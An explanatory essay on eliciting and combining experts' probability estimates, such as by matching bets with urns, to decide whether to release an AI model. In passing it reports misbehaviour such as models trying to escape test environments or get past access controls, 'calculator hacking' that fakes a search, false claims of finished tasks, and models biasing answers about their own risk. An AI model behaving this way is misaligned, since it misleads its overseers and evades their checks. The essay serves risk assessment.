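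Matching has done best when people judge their own performance. In *In search of good probability assessors*, Hollard, Massoni and Vergnaud (2015) used matching, the quadratic rule or a plain question to find out how confident participants were that they had succeeded at a cognitive task and a perceptual one. They measured calibration and *discrimination*, which is how well the stated chances separate successes from failures. If 2% of releases fail, a forecaster who says 2% before every release is perfectly calibrated, but those forecasts don't distinguish the releases that fail from the ones that don't.

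Matching gave the best discrimination, the quadratic rule reduced overconfidence, and the plain question also produced accurate answers. Hollard and colleagues preferred matching overall, partly because of its theoretical properties and its consistent results across the two tasks. Benoît and colleagues found that people's liking for betting on themselves inflates matching probabilities, which could help explain the mixed result. If this liking raises everyone's answers by a similar amount, it worsens calibration but keeps the more confident answers above the less confident ones.

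In a related 2014 experiment by Massoni, Vergnaud and Thibault Gajdos, participants completed 100 trials. In each, they saw two circles of dots, chose the one they thought had more, and stated their confidence. The researchers compared these statements with a statistical model of how confident each participant should have been. Matching came closer to the model than the plain question did, partly because some unpaid participants left their answer at the default of 75%. Under the quadratic rule, answers clustered at 50% and 100%. Risk aversion can explain the cluster at 50%, but the one at 100% seems to reflect confusion.

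### When explaining the payment makes answers worse

A method can reward truthful answers in theory and still lead people to give untruthful ones. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested the lottery-ticket rule on 299 students in Pittsburgh. A computer picked a red or a blue urn, and the screen showed the chance that it had picked the red one, which was 20%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 80%. In each of ten rounds, participants first had to report this chance back. They could win $8, and all of them read that accurate answers gave the best chance of winning. The groups differed in what else they learned about the payment.

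| What participants learned about the payment | False answers |
|---|---|
| The exact chances of winning for every possible answer | 41.5% |
| The same, plus a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% |
| A description in words, without numbers | 24.5% |
| Only that accurate answers were best | 21.7% |

In the first group, 85% of participants gave at least one false answer, and the false answers were off by nearly 17 percentage points on average. When the true chance wasn't 50%, more than half of the answers were wrong, and the errors tended towards 50%. One student explained staying at 50% "because you get a 75 percent chance of getting the $8 anyways". In another group, participants learned about the payment gradually, through feedback after each round. Their error rate rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

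The temptation to give a false answer under a scoring rule may be strongest for rare events. Suppose an engineer believes a failure has a 1% chance but says 11%. Her chance of winning after a failure rises from 2% to 21%, while her chance after no failure falls only from 99.99% to 98.79%. Her overall chance of winning falls by one percentage point, and in return she gets what feels like insurance. Matching offers no such insurance against a failure, because a person who bets on the failure and wants equal chances either way would have to lower her answer. But a false answer reduces her overall chance of winning just as little under matching, so a long table of payments could confuse people there too. The company should explain the scheme in words and offer the full arithmetic to anyone who asks.

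### The newest comparisons

Two recent studies count against complicated methods in general. *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online* (Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, 2026) compared matching, the lottery-ticket rule and an unpaid question. Both paid methods took more time and effort without improving accuracy. The lottery-ticket rule produced systematically larger errors than the unpaid question. Matching also did worse than the unpaid question, but by less, and its errors were less systematic. People with good numerical skills made smaller errors under matching but not under the lottery-ticket rule. According to *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, participants who found matching difficult often put in more effort, which improved their accuracy.

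Zihlmann (2026), in *Compressed Beliefs*, found a problem that proper payment doesn't cure. He asked 101 people how likely they were to rank first in a random group of four. Those who divided their probability between "first" and "not first" gave themselves a 38% chance on average. Those who divided it among all four ranks gave themselves 22%. Both groups had the same incentives, and the right average is 25%. Zihlmann explains the gap by a default that comes from the form of the question, 50% with two categories and 25% with four:

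stated chance = (1 − w) × belief + w × default

Here w is the weight on the default. Moving the default by 25 points moved the answers by 16, so w was about 0.64. A much smaller weight would still matter for a rare failure. If an engineer believes the chance of a break-in is 1% and w = 0.05, she would say 3.5% when the options are "break-in" and "no break-in", but 2.6% when they are "no attempt", "blocked attempt" and "break-in". Matching is probably affected too, because a bet on the failure also divides the future into two, and because the effect closely resembles the insensitivity that raises matching probabilities for unlikely events.

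### Why the results differ

The students in Danz and colleagues' study could see the right answer on the screen and only had to repeat it, so additional explanation could do little except distract them. An engineer judging the chance of a break-in has no such answer to copy, so a method that makes the engineer think harder could help more.

Burfurd and Wilkening (2021) found some support for this in *Cognitive heterogeneity and complex belief elicitation*, which returned to the two-bucket task from their 2018 study. Matching and an unpaid question were about equally accurate overall. But under matching, errors grew less as the problems became harder, and the gap between people who reasoned consistently about probability and people who didn't was wider. Charness and colleagues add that matching did better than the unpaid question among the better reasoners on the hard problem, while the unpaid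 question did better when the draws carried no information, especially among weaker reasoners. In a follow-up experiment, though, tests of intelligence and mental effort didn't predict which method would suit a person better.

The comparison also depends on the measure of success. The plain question did as well as matching on accuracy in the splitting game, but worse on discrimination in the confidence tasks. An AI developer needs both. Payment helped in the splitting game only with predicting people's own behaviour, and a company deciding on a release has less use for predicting how an engineer will behave.

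Researchers have also used the word "matching" for several different procedures. Charles Holt and Angela Smith compared their two-stage menu with a version in which people state a number and with two forms of the quadratic rule. The menu had the smallest average error, but the difference was significant only against a quadratic table without probability labels. Charness and colleagues consider a list of choices the simplest form of matching. They consider stating a number or bidding in an auction harder, but still simpler than scoring rules. Because these procedures differ, a poor result for one doesn't rule out the confirmed list described earlier.

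In most comparisons between matching and a plain question, the people who chose between bets were paid for their answers and the people who stated a percentage weren't. When matching did better, the reason may have been the money, the concrete comparison with a known chance, or both. The reason matters here because payment has little influence on answers when the chances are small. An unpaid urn would provide most of the benefit if it came from the comparison, but the company might see no benefit if it came from the money.

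### From students to AI staff

Matching could work better or worse with a developer's engineers than with students in a laboratory. Engineers are used to numbers, which should favour matching if the results on numerical skill carry over. They also know the subject and may take the question seriously without being paid. But no participant in these experiments had anything like millions of dollars in shares that depended on the event. Participants also usually learned the result, or could have learned it, within about an hour, so they weren't working for a prize many months away.

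The evidence is most limited for rare events. Danz and colleagues tested no probability below 20%. Tanjim Hossain and Ryo Okui tested lower ones when they compared the lottery-ticket rule with the quadratic rule, again using urns whose contents participants knew. The lottery-ticket rule did better at 25% and 75%, but at 10% and 90% participants showed little tendency to state anything near the truth under either rule. Given these results, there is no reason to assume that people can accurately report a chance as small as one in a thousand when they also have to estimate it.

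Average errors in percentage points also don't show whether a method is accurate enough for rare events. An error of two points is very small when the true probability is 50%, but it can turn a 1% risk into 3%. A method could beat another by several points in one of these comparisons and still be useless for telling a risk of 1 in 100 from one of 1 in 1,000.

There is a little evidence from people other than students. Zihlmann found the same pull towards a default among 415 sports bettors and among 2,477 people in a household survey run by the German central bank. The survey asked for the chance that inflation would be between −2% and 2%, and changing the question's categories raised the average answer by half, from 6% to 9%.

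In *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, participants traded on geopolitical events and, before each trade, stated how likely the event was on a scale from 0 to 100. When researchers combined these answers using methods validated in earlier work, the combined forecasts were at least as accurate as the market's prices. This suggests that plain percentages about real events can contain as much information as bets do. But the result is for the combined answers of a crowd, and a company may have only five people who understand its safeguards.

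Researchers appear to have paid less attention to professionals. Danz and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Glenn Harrison and Richard Phillips, the "chief risk officer project", as evidence that the lottery-ticket rule outperforms the quadratic one, but this doesn't bear on matching. None of the experiments described above tested an AI developer's staff, and none concentrated on chances of 1% or less. The case for using matching to elicit these small chances from AI developers' staff therefore rests on theory and on an analogy with students judging moderate chances. The analogy is weak, so a company shouldn't expect matching to be more accurate merely because it did better in some experiments.

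### When the extra effort is worthwhile

Asking outright is enough when the company needs a rough ranking. Suppose it has 40 possible failures. Matching each one for and against, with seven urns per search, would require 560 choices from every engineer. Typing 40 percentages takes a few minutes, and the company can then choose the two or three failures that need closer study. The form should have an empty box, or one that reads "1 in ___", since a default or a set of ranges can influence the answer.

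Asking outright is also better when a bet could rarely or never be settled, as with hidden misalignment or the later steps of an event tree.

If the event can happen many times, Charness and colleagues suggest a simpler kind of payment. The facilitator asks how many of the next 100 test runs will end with the model trying to leave its test environment, and pays a fixed prize for a guess that is exactly right or close. This method is easy to understand, but researchers have hardly compared it with the alternatives. It can't replace a bet on whether a particular release will lead to a break-in, because that release happens only once.

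Matching is worth the effort when a few numbers could decide whether the company releases the model, a panel can determine whether the event happened, and the respondents have time to practise. Its most useful feature is then the concrete comparison. An engineer who says "about 1%" may mean little more than "unlikely". If she would give up the bet on the failure for a bet on drawing a red ball from an urn with two red balls in 1,000, she may mean something much lower. The bet on no failure also helps check her attitude to ambiguity, which a single percentage can't do.

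Stopping people from shading their answers is a weaker reason to choose matching. When a respondent's shares are worth millions, no sensible prize can outweigh them, and asking outright and anonymously would probably do as much for honesty at a fraction of the cost. Matching can help more with carelessness, or with a mild wish to please the organisers, if the prize is large enough to notice.

As a quicker compromise, the facilitator can ask each person for a percentage and then test it with two or three urns. An engineer who has said 2% should prefer betting on the failure to betting on a red ball from an urn with 10 red balls in 1,000, but should prefer the urn if it has 40. If she chooses otherwise, she may have misplaced a decimal point, disliked the unknown odds, or not thought much about the number, and the facilitator can go on to the full search with her.

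## Checking, combining and using the answers

After the sessions, the company has several red-ball counts from each person to use in deciding on a release. It should check each person's answers for contradictions before averaging anything, because a wrong click is hard to spot in an average and easy to fix while the person still remembers the session.

### Four checks on one person's answers

Suppose two engineers, Ruth and Daniel, each answer six questions with an urn of 1,000 balls. (All figures for the invented company are illustrative.)

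| Bet | Ruth's red balls | Daniel's red balls |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in within 90 days | 26 | 48 |
| No break-in within 90 days | 966 | 896 |
| First break-in on days 1 to 45 | 15 | 60 |
| First break-in on days 46 to 90 | 13 | 45 |
| Break-in within 30 days | 10 | 52 |
| Break-in within 90 days, asked again | 28 | 96 |

The facilitator goes through the checks in this order:

1. Failure and no failure should add up to about 1,000. Ruth's answers add up to 992 and Daniel's to 944.
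2. The parts should add up to the whole. Ruth's two halves come to 28, close to her 26 for the full period. Daniel's come to 105, more than twice his 48.
3. A longer period should not get a lower chance. Daniel gives 52 for 30 days and 48 for 90, though any break-in in the first 30 days is also a break-in within 90.
4. A repeated question should get about the same answer. Ruth moves from 26 to 28, and Daniel from 48 to 96.

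Small chances should be compared by their ratio. When two answers should imply the same chance, a workable rule is to query them if one implied chance is at least twice the other. Ruth's "no failure" answer implies 3.4% and her first answer implies 2.6%, so her answers pass. Daniel's answers to the same questions imply 10.4% and 4.8%, so they need to be queried because the first figure is more than twice the second.

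Only the third contradiction is certainly a mistake. Insensitivity can also make two halves add up to far more than the whole. Repeating the question helps to tell insensitivity from a mistake, because insensitivity should affect the answer again, while a mistake usually won't recur. When the facilitator asks Daniel again, he stops at 96, which fits his other answers. His first search had ended just below 50, where a wrong click at the 50-ball urn would have left him.

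The facilitator shows Daniel the conflicting answers and asks which he stands by, without suggesting one. Daniel chooses 96. His 48 stays on record with a note on why he changed it. The facilitator also reviews Ruth's answers with her, using the same script, although she passed. Taking the midpoint of the bets for and against, as before, gives 3% for Ruth and 10% for Daniel. If Daniel had insisted on both 48 and 896, the company could have reported his answer as a range and shown the group's result with and without him, rather than quietly dropping the most worried person on the panel.

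The company learns more from related questions when they are far apart in the session. In *The Wisdom of the Coherent* (2023), Collins, Mandel and colleagues reanalysed two experiments in which 58 students judged related statements on 60 topics, such as whether Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, whether Buzz Aldrin was, and whether one of the two was. Giving more weight to people whose answers fitted together cut the average error by up to 21%, and it helped more when the related statements were spread out. Collins and colleagues suggest that someone who knows the answer will be consistent even after dozens of other questions, while someone who is guessing has to remember the earlier guess to be consistent. The company should therefore mix these questions with ones about other failures, save the first answers, and only then show them all on one screen.

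Consistency is some evidence of skill. In *Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters*, Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein (2025) built a questionnaire on the rules of probability, and people who scored higher on it forecast more accurately in three tournaments. But an engineer who stops at 500 red balls for both failure and no failure passes the first check perfectly, even if she knows nothing about the system. Collins and colleagues also warn that people who are certain and wrong tend to be consistent, so giving consistent people much more weight sometimes made the combined answer worse. With matching, a well-informed engineer may also fail a check only because she dislikes unknown odds. With five respondents, it seems wiser to use the checks to find mistakes than to decide whose answer counts most.

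A computer can also remove contradictions by finding the nearest set of answers that obeys the rules. If the two halves add up to d more than the whole, the method that Collins and colleagues use takes d/3 from each half and adds d/3 to the whole. Ruth's 15, 13 and 26 become about 14.3, 12.3 and 26.7. This works badly for very small chances. Answers of 1, 30 and 22 would become −2, 27 and 25, so the program has to set the first to zero, which erases a 1 in 1,000 risk. *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) discusses a different measure of distance, binary KL-divergence, under which a change of one ball matters far more at 1 in 1,000 than at 500 in 1,000. This measure suits rare failures better, but asking the engineer is better than using either method.

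### Testing answers against outcomes

Consistent answers can all be wrong, and the obvious way to test them is to compare them with what happens. Suppose staff have given 100 independent cases a 1% chance of failure each, and none fails. If 1% was right, the chance of no failures was 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. If the true rate was 3%, it was 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 0.05. The absence of failures is therefore evidence for 1% over 3%, by a factor of about 8.

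That is useful evidence, but a single failure among the 100 would have cut the ratio to about 2.5 to 1. A clean record also can't show that 1% was low enough, because it favours 0.1% over 1% by about 2.5 to 1. Few developers will ever have 100 comparable cases. With 10 releases and no failures, the evidence for 1% over 3% is only about 1.2 to 1, which should hardly change anyone's mind.

A company might try to reach 100 cases by asking about many failures of one model. Those cases aren't independent, since one hole in the safeguards could cause a dozen failures at once or none. Releases two years apart aren't very comparable either. Some failures also go undiscovered, so the record shows fewer than actually occurred.

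The problem is worse for catastrophes. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) explain that nobody can show an estimate of catastrophic risk is valid until outcomes arrive, and the estimate is meant to help prevent those outcomes. They suggest checking parts of an estimate by experiment. The invented company could ask staff how often the model will try to get past an access control in the next 1,000 test runs, and then run them. Accurate answers would show that an engineer understands the model's behaviour in tests, but would be weaker evidence of how well she judges customers, outside systems and the panel's chance of finding a break-in.

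### Failures that are better counted

If a failure is common enough, a developer can measure its rate before release instead of relying on people's judgment. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, June 2026) describes a way to do this, called Deployment Simulation. It takes real conversations with an older model, deletes the last reply, and has the new model write another. Automated graders look for misbehaviour in the new replies, and the rate they find becomes the forecast. After release, OpenAI compares the forecast with the rate the same graders find in real use.

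OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about tools. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would typically be estimated as about 15 or 7 in 100,000. None of the matching experiments described earlier included a comparable test on released AI models.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, report that their worst forecast for the model GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. It concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Overall, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that every rate would stay where it had been for the previous model, though they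 were better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least half. The researchers revised these forecasts after the release, but before looking at the results. They attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, which engineers can reduce.

According to OpenAI, the method also can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. An entirely new kind of misbehaviour must be more common than that to be noticed. With about 700,000 conversations, Williams and colleagues put the threshold at roughly 1 in 35,000.

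This floor leaves little overlap between the simulation and matching. If we treat each use as one message, a failure at the 1 in 200,000 floor would happen about five times in a million uses, and the chance of at least one would be over 99%. Almost anything the simulation can measure is therefore nearly certain to happen after a large release, so it is more useful to estimate how often it will happen. The break-in that happens once in 10 million uses is 50 times rarer than the floor, but it still has a 9.5% chance of happening at least once in a million uses. A company would not want to ignore that risk, and replaying a million conversations would probably not reveal it.

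The company should count failures that are frequent, happen in ordinary conversations and are visible in a transcript, such as forbidden content, invented facts and false claims to have finished a task. It should ask staff about failures that are rare, depend on abilities the old model lacked, or depend on how outside systems and people respond.

Agents are an awkward middle case because replaying their work on live systems could cause the very break-in the company is worried about. OpenAI therefore had another language model imitate the tools' responses in about 120,000 coding sessions by its own staff. In the best version, a model asked to pick out the real session chose the imitation 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Suppose the invented company replays 120,000 sessions and sees no attempted break-in. If the true rate were 1 in 40,000, or 25 attempts per million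 sessions, the company would still see none about 5% of the time. The count belongs in the file that staff read before they choose between bets, but it doesn't replace their judgement.

Outside evaluators can run a rougher version using public chat data. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, used about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. In a sample of that size, a behaviour that occurs in 0.003% of replies has a 95% chance of appearing at least once. The forecasts were informative for ordinary chat, but the errors were about 37 times as large for the kinds of misbehaviour most connected with agents. A break-in is in this second group.

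### Combining five answers

Suppose the company has set a limit of 1% on the chance of the break-in, and that five people, after the checks, give chances of 0.1%, 0.5%, 0.8%, 3% and 10%. The last two answers are Ruth's and Daniel's. The company could reasonably combine the five answers in at least three ways.

The mean is the sum of the five answers divided by five. The median is the middle answer when they are sorted by size. The geometric mean of odds is calculated by converting each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), multiplying the five odds, taking the fifth root, and converting the result back into a probability. The table also shows what happens if one person changes an answer.

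| Answers | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 0.5%, 0.8%, 3%, 10% | 2.88% | 0.80% | 1.06% |
| Lowest falls to 0.01% | 2.86% | 0.80% | 0.67% |
| Highest falls to 5% | 1.88% | 0.80% | 0.91% |

When the original answers are combined using the median, the model meets the limit. It narrowly misses the limit with the geometric mean and misses it by a wide margin with the mean. A manager who could choose the method after seeing the answers could therefore determine whether the model meets the limit.

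The second row shows a weakness of the geometric mean for this purpose. One person who moves from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 brings the group's combined answer under the limit, although few people can tell such chances apart and the payment scheme barely rewards them for trying. The median has the opposite fault, because it doesn't reflect how high the highest answer is. It would be 0.8% whether Daniel said 4% or 90%.

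The argument for the mean is that the company doesn't know who is right. If each of the five is equally likely to be right, there is a one in five chance that the risk is 10%, which alone adds 2 percentage points to the estimate. To get below 1%, the company would need a reason to think that Daniel is probably wrong. One possible reason is insensitivity, which can turn a belief of 1% into a matching probability of nearly 9%. Such an error matters because the mean depends heavily on the highest answers. Daniel's other answers and his written reasons should show whether he really believes 10%. If he does, the mean seems the best choice for a safety limit, because the other two methods can hide one person's serious warning. For a skewed estimate that isn't tied to a limit, such as the number of attempted break-ins, the median is often more informative. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026)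 likewise uses the mean for single values and the median for skewed quantities.

Averaging can also produce contradictory answers when people skip questions. *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* points out that simple averaging requires every expert to be consistent and to answer every question. Suppose one engineer gives a 4% chance of a failure within 30 days and 6% within 90, and a colleague gives only a 90-day answer, of 1%. Neither engineer is inconsistent, but the averages are 4% for 30 days and 3.5% for 90, which is impossible because the 90 days include the first 30.

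### Independent answers and outsiders

Five experts' answers are more informative than one only if they are partly independent. The usual procedure for collecting them is the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. Experts first answer alone and write down their reasons. A facilitator then circulates an anonymous summary, and the experts revise their answers, sometimes over several rounds.

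The discussion is useful because it exposes misreadings of the question. Lorenz and Fritz repeated a study of ransomware with panels of simulated experts, and the panels' estimates of the ransom were too low. The reasons the panels gave showed that most of the simulated experts had multiplied the average payment by the chance that a victim pays, when the question concerned only victims who do pay. Clearer wording removed most of the shortfall. Staff might similarly disagree about the break-in because one of them is counting failed attempts.

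But discussion also makes people agree for worse reasons. Lorenz and Fritz note that human experts moved towards the panel's average after feedback, even though they didn't give the average as a reason. At least for simulated panels, Lorenz and Fritz recommend the spread of the first-round answers as a better sign of uncertainty than the final spread. The company should keep the answers from both rounds. If the five answers ran from 0.1% to 10% before the meeting and from 1% to 2% after it, whoever decides on the release needs to know whether an argument narrowed the range and, if so, which one.

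Some of the panel should come from outside the developer, because outsiders hold no shares in it and are less likely to make the same assumptions as its staff. Jackson and colleagues report that people who understand both AI and the field at risk are scarce, and that skilled general forecasters may do as well as specialists on some questions. It is unknown whether this extends to technical judgements about AI-assisted attacks. Jackson and colleagues also warn against letting an organisation audit a developer to which it sells services. A reasonable panel of five might have three members of staff, an independent evaluator and a forecaster, all with the same file and access to the model.

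### Language models as simulated experts

A company could add language models to the panel or replace the panel with them. Lorenz and Fritz used language models to simulate panels of five experts, each with a different professional background. The simulated panels estimated how often an AI agent would succeed on three sets of cybersecurity tasks, given the results of other agents. The average error of the two leading models they tested was between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for using the other agents' average as the estimate. In a separate comparison with two panels of human experts, one model's estimates were closer to those of one human panel than the two human panels' estimates were to each other.

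The company can cheaply rerun simulated experts whenever the evidence changes. It can also remove one test result from the file and see how far the estimate moves, which would be hard with people who have already read that result.

The evidence doesn't show that simulated experts can estimate a 1% chance of failure, though, because errors of about five points are far too large for that. The simulated experts also did worse on cases less like the known ones, and a new model's first break-in is very unlike them. Five simulated experts also shouldn't be counted as five independent opinions. Giving the same model different backgrounds changed the ransomware estimates by 2.4 points on average before discussion and by only 0.5 afterwards. Using a different model changed them by 4.4 points even after discussion.

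Jackson and colleagues raise the problem of circularity, since the estimate would come from the same kind of system whose risk the company is trying to measure. A more capable system might also recognise the purpose of the question and give a biased answer. This is especially worrying if the company asks the new model, or a close relative of it, about the new model's release. Jackson and colleagues don't rule out simulated experts, partly because human experts are so scarce, but they want much more testing and human oversight. Policymakers may also trust simulated experts less than human ones.

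Matching is also difficult with a language model, because the model has no use for $1,000. The company would have to ask it for a percentage instead. Language models are probably most useful before the human panel meets, when models from several developers can look for ambiguities in the definition and for routes to a break-in that the file leaves out. If the company does collect the models' estimates, it should report them separately and keep them out of the average.

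### What to report to whoever decides

A single figure of 2.88% would hide most of what the company has learned. The report should open with the full definition of the failure, the dates and the forecast of use, followed by every answer. For the invented panel, it might look like this:

| Respondent | Failure | No failure | Corrected chance | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards engineer | 1 | 999 | 0.1% | Safeguards blocked every attempt in tests |
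| Product engineer | 4 | 994 | 0.5% | Few customers give the model network access |
| Outside evaluator | 7 | 991 | 0.8% | The model rarely ignores a refusal |
| Ruth, tester | 26 | 966 | 3% | Long tasks sometimes make the model reckless |
| Daniel, tester | 96 (first 48) | 896 | 10% | Earlier models broke in, and nobody noticed for months |

If anonymity matters, the company can replace the names and job titles with letters. It should also state how long each person worked with the model, who has a financial stake, whether the bets were real, and what the simulation counted. It should give the spread its own sentence, since the highest answer is 100 times the lowest. The reasons people give often matter more than their numbers. For example, the safeguards engineer and Daniel disagree partly about whether the tests resemble real use, which the company could investigate before the release.

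Every correction should appear next to the original answer, because corrections can change the decision. In this example the staff bet on whether the panel would *find* a break-in by the deadline. If the panel would find only 60% of break-ins, the median estimate of the chance that one happens is 0.8/0.6, or 1.3%, instead of 0.8%, and the mean rises to 4.8%. The original median met the 1% limit, but after this correction no method of combining the answers does. Whoever sets the limit has to specify whether it covers all break-ins or only those that are found.

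*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes an arrangement in which developers estimate the risk, independent experts audit the work, and regulators compare the result with a limit set in advance. A company acting alone can copy part of this. Before the first session, it can write down the limit, the event it applies to, the method of combining answers and the rule for querying contradictions, and give a copy to the outside panel. Respondents shouldn't see the limit. Managers can still release the model if the result is above the limit, but they will have to give their reasons in writing.
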